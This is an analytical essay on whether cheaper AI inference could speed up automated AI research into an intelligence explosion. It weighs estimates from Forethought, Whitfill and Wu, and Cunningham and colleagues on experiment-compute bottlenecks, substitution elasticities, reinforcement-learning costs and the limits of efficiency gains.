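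Cheap copies can also create new capabilities when answers are easy to check. If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, a hundredfold fall in inference cost means a solution costs about what a single attempt used to. Another commenter on Greenblatt and Mallen's post uses a similar case to argue that the line between doing known tasks more cheaply and doing new tasks is fuzzy. But when answers are hard to check, more attempts mostly produce more wrong answers to sort through.

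The first AI able to do a researcher's job may be very expensive to run, as record-setting models have been. Forethought's starting case has 30 AI systems per researcher, each running at 30-fold speed. Its simplest formula gives a 15-fold acceleration, with the number of systems contributing a factor of 2.8 and their speed a factor of 5.5. If each system cost ten times as much, the company could run only three per researcher, and the acceleration would fall to about 7.6-fold.

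This delays or weakens the start of the loop without changing how strongly each improvement leads to the next. The cost of a new capability may also fall quickly. A tenfold fall takes about two years at the adjusted price rate, but eight months at the 31-fold yearly rate that Gundlach and colleagues found for the highest scores on GPQA Diamond. That faster rate came from a growing market in which several developers trained new models. A single company with a fixed supply of chips would have to use some of them to train its cheaper models.

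### Experiments as a bottleneck

AI researchers still have to test their ideas, and cheaper inference does not by itself supply compute for pre-training experiments. How much this matters depends on how well extra thought can replace experiments. Suppose labour and experiment compute are equally important, and labour grows a thousandfold while compute stays fixed. With the kind of formula Whitfill and Wu use, research input would grow 266-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 2, 32-fold at 1, and only twofold at 0.5.

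If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, the shortage of experiments eventually stops the feedback loop, however cheap AI researchers become, unless improvements become easier to find as algorithms advance. In that case, a fixed number of human researchers could have started an intelligence explosion on their own, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

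One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing became cheaper relative to wages, these companies used more compute per employee. A large shift suggests that compute and labour are good substitutes. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

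Their alternative calculation counts experiments close to the size of the best models:

number of frontier experiments = x × research compute / training compute

The factor x is the benefit of learning from smaller experiments. If tests a thousandth of the size are enough, x is 1,000. When the best models grow as fast as research compute, the company can't run more of these experiments than before. In this case, the estimated elasticity was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is consistent with zero, which would mean that thought and experiments cannot replace each other at all.

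The data are too weak to choose between these results. Whitfill and Wu did not have research compute for each company and year, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, apart from the factor x. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of research and development compute went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The size of a constant ratio would not affect the elasticity, but a ratio that changed over time could seriously distort it.

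An informal calculation in the discussion of Greenblatt and Mallen's post uses a middle value for the elasticity, 1. It starts from Greenblatt's guess that researchers would work 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which gives compute a weight of 0.4 and labour a weight of 0.6. If algorithms improved 3.5-fold a year while compute grew fourfold and effective labour 1.6-fold, r would be 1.5. Holding compute fixed reduces r to 0.9, just below the level at which progress accelerates.

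This bottleneck may slow work on runtime efficiency less than work on training. An engineer can often test a faster low-level program on one server, while a new model design may need a large training run. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to verify, and give inference optimization as an example. However, they warn that such work can produce only a short burst of progress. If two processes each account for half of a cost and AI cuts one to a tenth, the total falls by only 45%, and it can never fall by more than half unless the other process improves too.

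More efficient inference can free some chips for experiments. If a company splits its chips equally between running AI researchers and running experiments, doubling runtime efficiency lets it run the same number of AI researchers on half as many chips and do 50% more experiments. But even if the AI researchers needed no chips at all, the company could only double its experiments.

Companies seem to be using more of their research compute to run AI. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduces a later OpenAI chart and says it shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from near zero in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. The more chips companies use to run AI for research, the more compute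 a runtime improvement can free for experiments.

### When training consists of generating text

Reinforcement learning weakens the separation between training and runtime efficiency, because the model has to write its own practice answers before it can learn from them. If generation accounts for a share g of the training cost and becomes F times cheaper, the total cost falls to this fraction of what it was:

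1 − g + g / F

By the usual estimates, a model with N parameters takes about 2N FLOP to generate a token and about 6N to learn from it. If the developer trains on every generated token once, generation accounts for a quarter of the operations. Its share of chip time can be much larger, because chips often use less of their arithmetic capacity when generating text. If they used 10% of their capacity while generating and 40% while learning (invented figures), generation would take 57% of the time. Cutting the cost of generation to a third would then reduce the cost of reinforcement learning by 38%. If reinforcement learning made up half of the total training cost, that total would fall by 19%.

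The saving is larger when a developer generates many attempts and learns from only a few, but even then, faster generation cannot reduce the cost of the learning step or pre-training. Outsiders cannot measure the overall effect well, and Cunningham and colleagues note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished.

Runtime gains probably help automated research by more than the effect of running extra copies, because they also reduce the compute needed for reinforcement learning experiments, which eases the shortage of experiment compute. This relief disappears if the company uses the saved compute for a larger training run and useful experiments have to grow in proportion.

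### How far efficiency can improve

Forethought estimates that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the first AI able to automate research fully before reaching its limits. It bases this range on training efficiency, assuming that training such an AI takes about 10²⁸ FLOP, compared with about 10²⁴ for a human lifetime of learning. AI would therefore need to become four orders of magnitude more efficient to match human learning, or two to six after allowing for uncertainty. Forethought then adds four to ten orders of magnitude for possible improvements on human learning.

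Part of the second figure comes from comparing the brain with a language model. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ connections but takes in only about 10⁹ data points in 30 years, assuming one per second. It is far too large for that much data under the compute-optimal rule for language models. Correcting the imbalance would save about 4.5 orders of magnitude of training compute, though the rule may not apply to brains.

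These figures describe how much more capable a model could become with the same training compute, not how much cheaper an AI researcher of fixed ability could become to run. The known limits on gains from overtraining, quantization and serving software are much closer, and going beyond them takes research on training and model design.

A nearby limit shortens the period of acceleration. Suppose, for illustration, that runtime efficiency can improve another thousandfold, or ten doublings, and that r falls steadily from 1.36 to zero over that range, as in Forethought's model. Then r would reach 1 after 2.6 doublings, and progress would begin to slow after the number of copies had grown only about sixfold.

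### One software variable or two

Many takeoff models, which forecast how quickly AI progress would accelerate, use one variable for all software improvements. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this variable, A, determines the number of AI researchers, though they note that a rise in A could also make those researchers more intelligent. In Forethought's model, AI research labour is proportional to a single level of software. This keeps the model simple but relies on judgement to decide how large a cost reduction is equivalent to a given improvement in capability.

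Tadepalli places the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, which the AI Futures Project published in 2025, among the models that measure research in a single unit. Forethought says the forecast relies less on estimates of r and more on how long people would need to build superhuman AI without AI's help. Superhuman skill at choosing research directions is also an important part of the forecast, so runtime savings alone are not equivalent to the progress it describes.

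Other models include more than software in the feedback loop. According to Forethought, Davidson's 2023 compute-centric model includes hardware research, growing spending on compute and partial automation. More chips can therefore support more AI researchers even if runtime efficiency stays the same. In a 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues treat AI as one sector in a network where progress in each sector can speed up the others. Their test for acceleration combines all these links, so a weak link from runtime efficiency might not prevent acceleration.

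World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* shows how much such results depend on bottlenecks. In its model, automating 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth, but this assumes that slow progress on human tasks cannot hold back the total. With bottlenecks, extra AI workers become less and less useful unless AI also learns new tasks quickly. This is close to Tadepalli's conclusion that copies and capability have to grow together.

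Forethought split the software variable when it checked its own estimate, counting only runtime gains. It started from an r of 1.4 for training efficiency in image recognition and reduced this to about 1, because a fourfold gain in training efficiency may only halve the cost of running a model. It then raised the estimate to between 1 and 2 to account for distillation, quantization, caching and similar techniques, and concluded that runtime gains alone were still fairly likely to be enough for acceleration.

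But that check leaves out reductions that Forethought makes in its main estimate. Forethought starts with 1.4, doubles it to account for better capabilities, and raises the result to 4 to account for post-training. It then lowers this to 3 because experiment compute is fixed, to 1.7 because the scale of hardware is fixed, and to 1.2 because improvements become harder to find near the limits. The same proportional reductions would lower the runtime-only range from 1–2 to 0.3–0.6. They may not all apply equally to runtime work, but if they do, the case for acceleration depends heavily on better models as well as cheaper ones.

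Cunningham and colleagues separate the inputs in a different way. They define algorithmic efficiency by training compute alone and treat inference compute as a separate resource. Their condition for acceleration is

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because training efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They measure capability on Epoch AI's index and estimate the last term at 6.5. For progress to accelerate, an extra point on the index therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or 15%. Their rough estimate since coding agents appeared is 9%, which is too low but apparently rising. Two of them, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration very loose and say the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming.

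This condition has no term for software that makes a given model cheaper to run, and adding one strengthens the loop. Cunningham and colleagues use an exchange rate in which one doubling of training efficiency improves AI researchers as much as one to two doublings of inference compute. They also assume that the effect of AI labour on research equals its share of research spending. The loop would then accelerate only if inference took at least half of that spending, and possibly all of it.

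If serving software and quantization keep adding 0.67 log points a year, they would provide another 0.61 doublings of AI labour for each doubling of research effort (0.67 divided by research growth of 1.10). The 0.67 figure is roughly what remains of the GPQA Diamond trend after accounting for the square-root rule. The spending share needed for acceleration would then fall to between about 39% and 63%, a substantial change that lasts only as long as those savings continue. No company has published what share of its research spending goes to inference.
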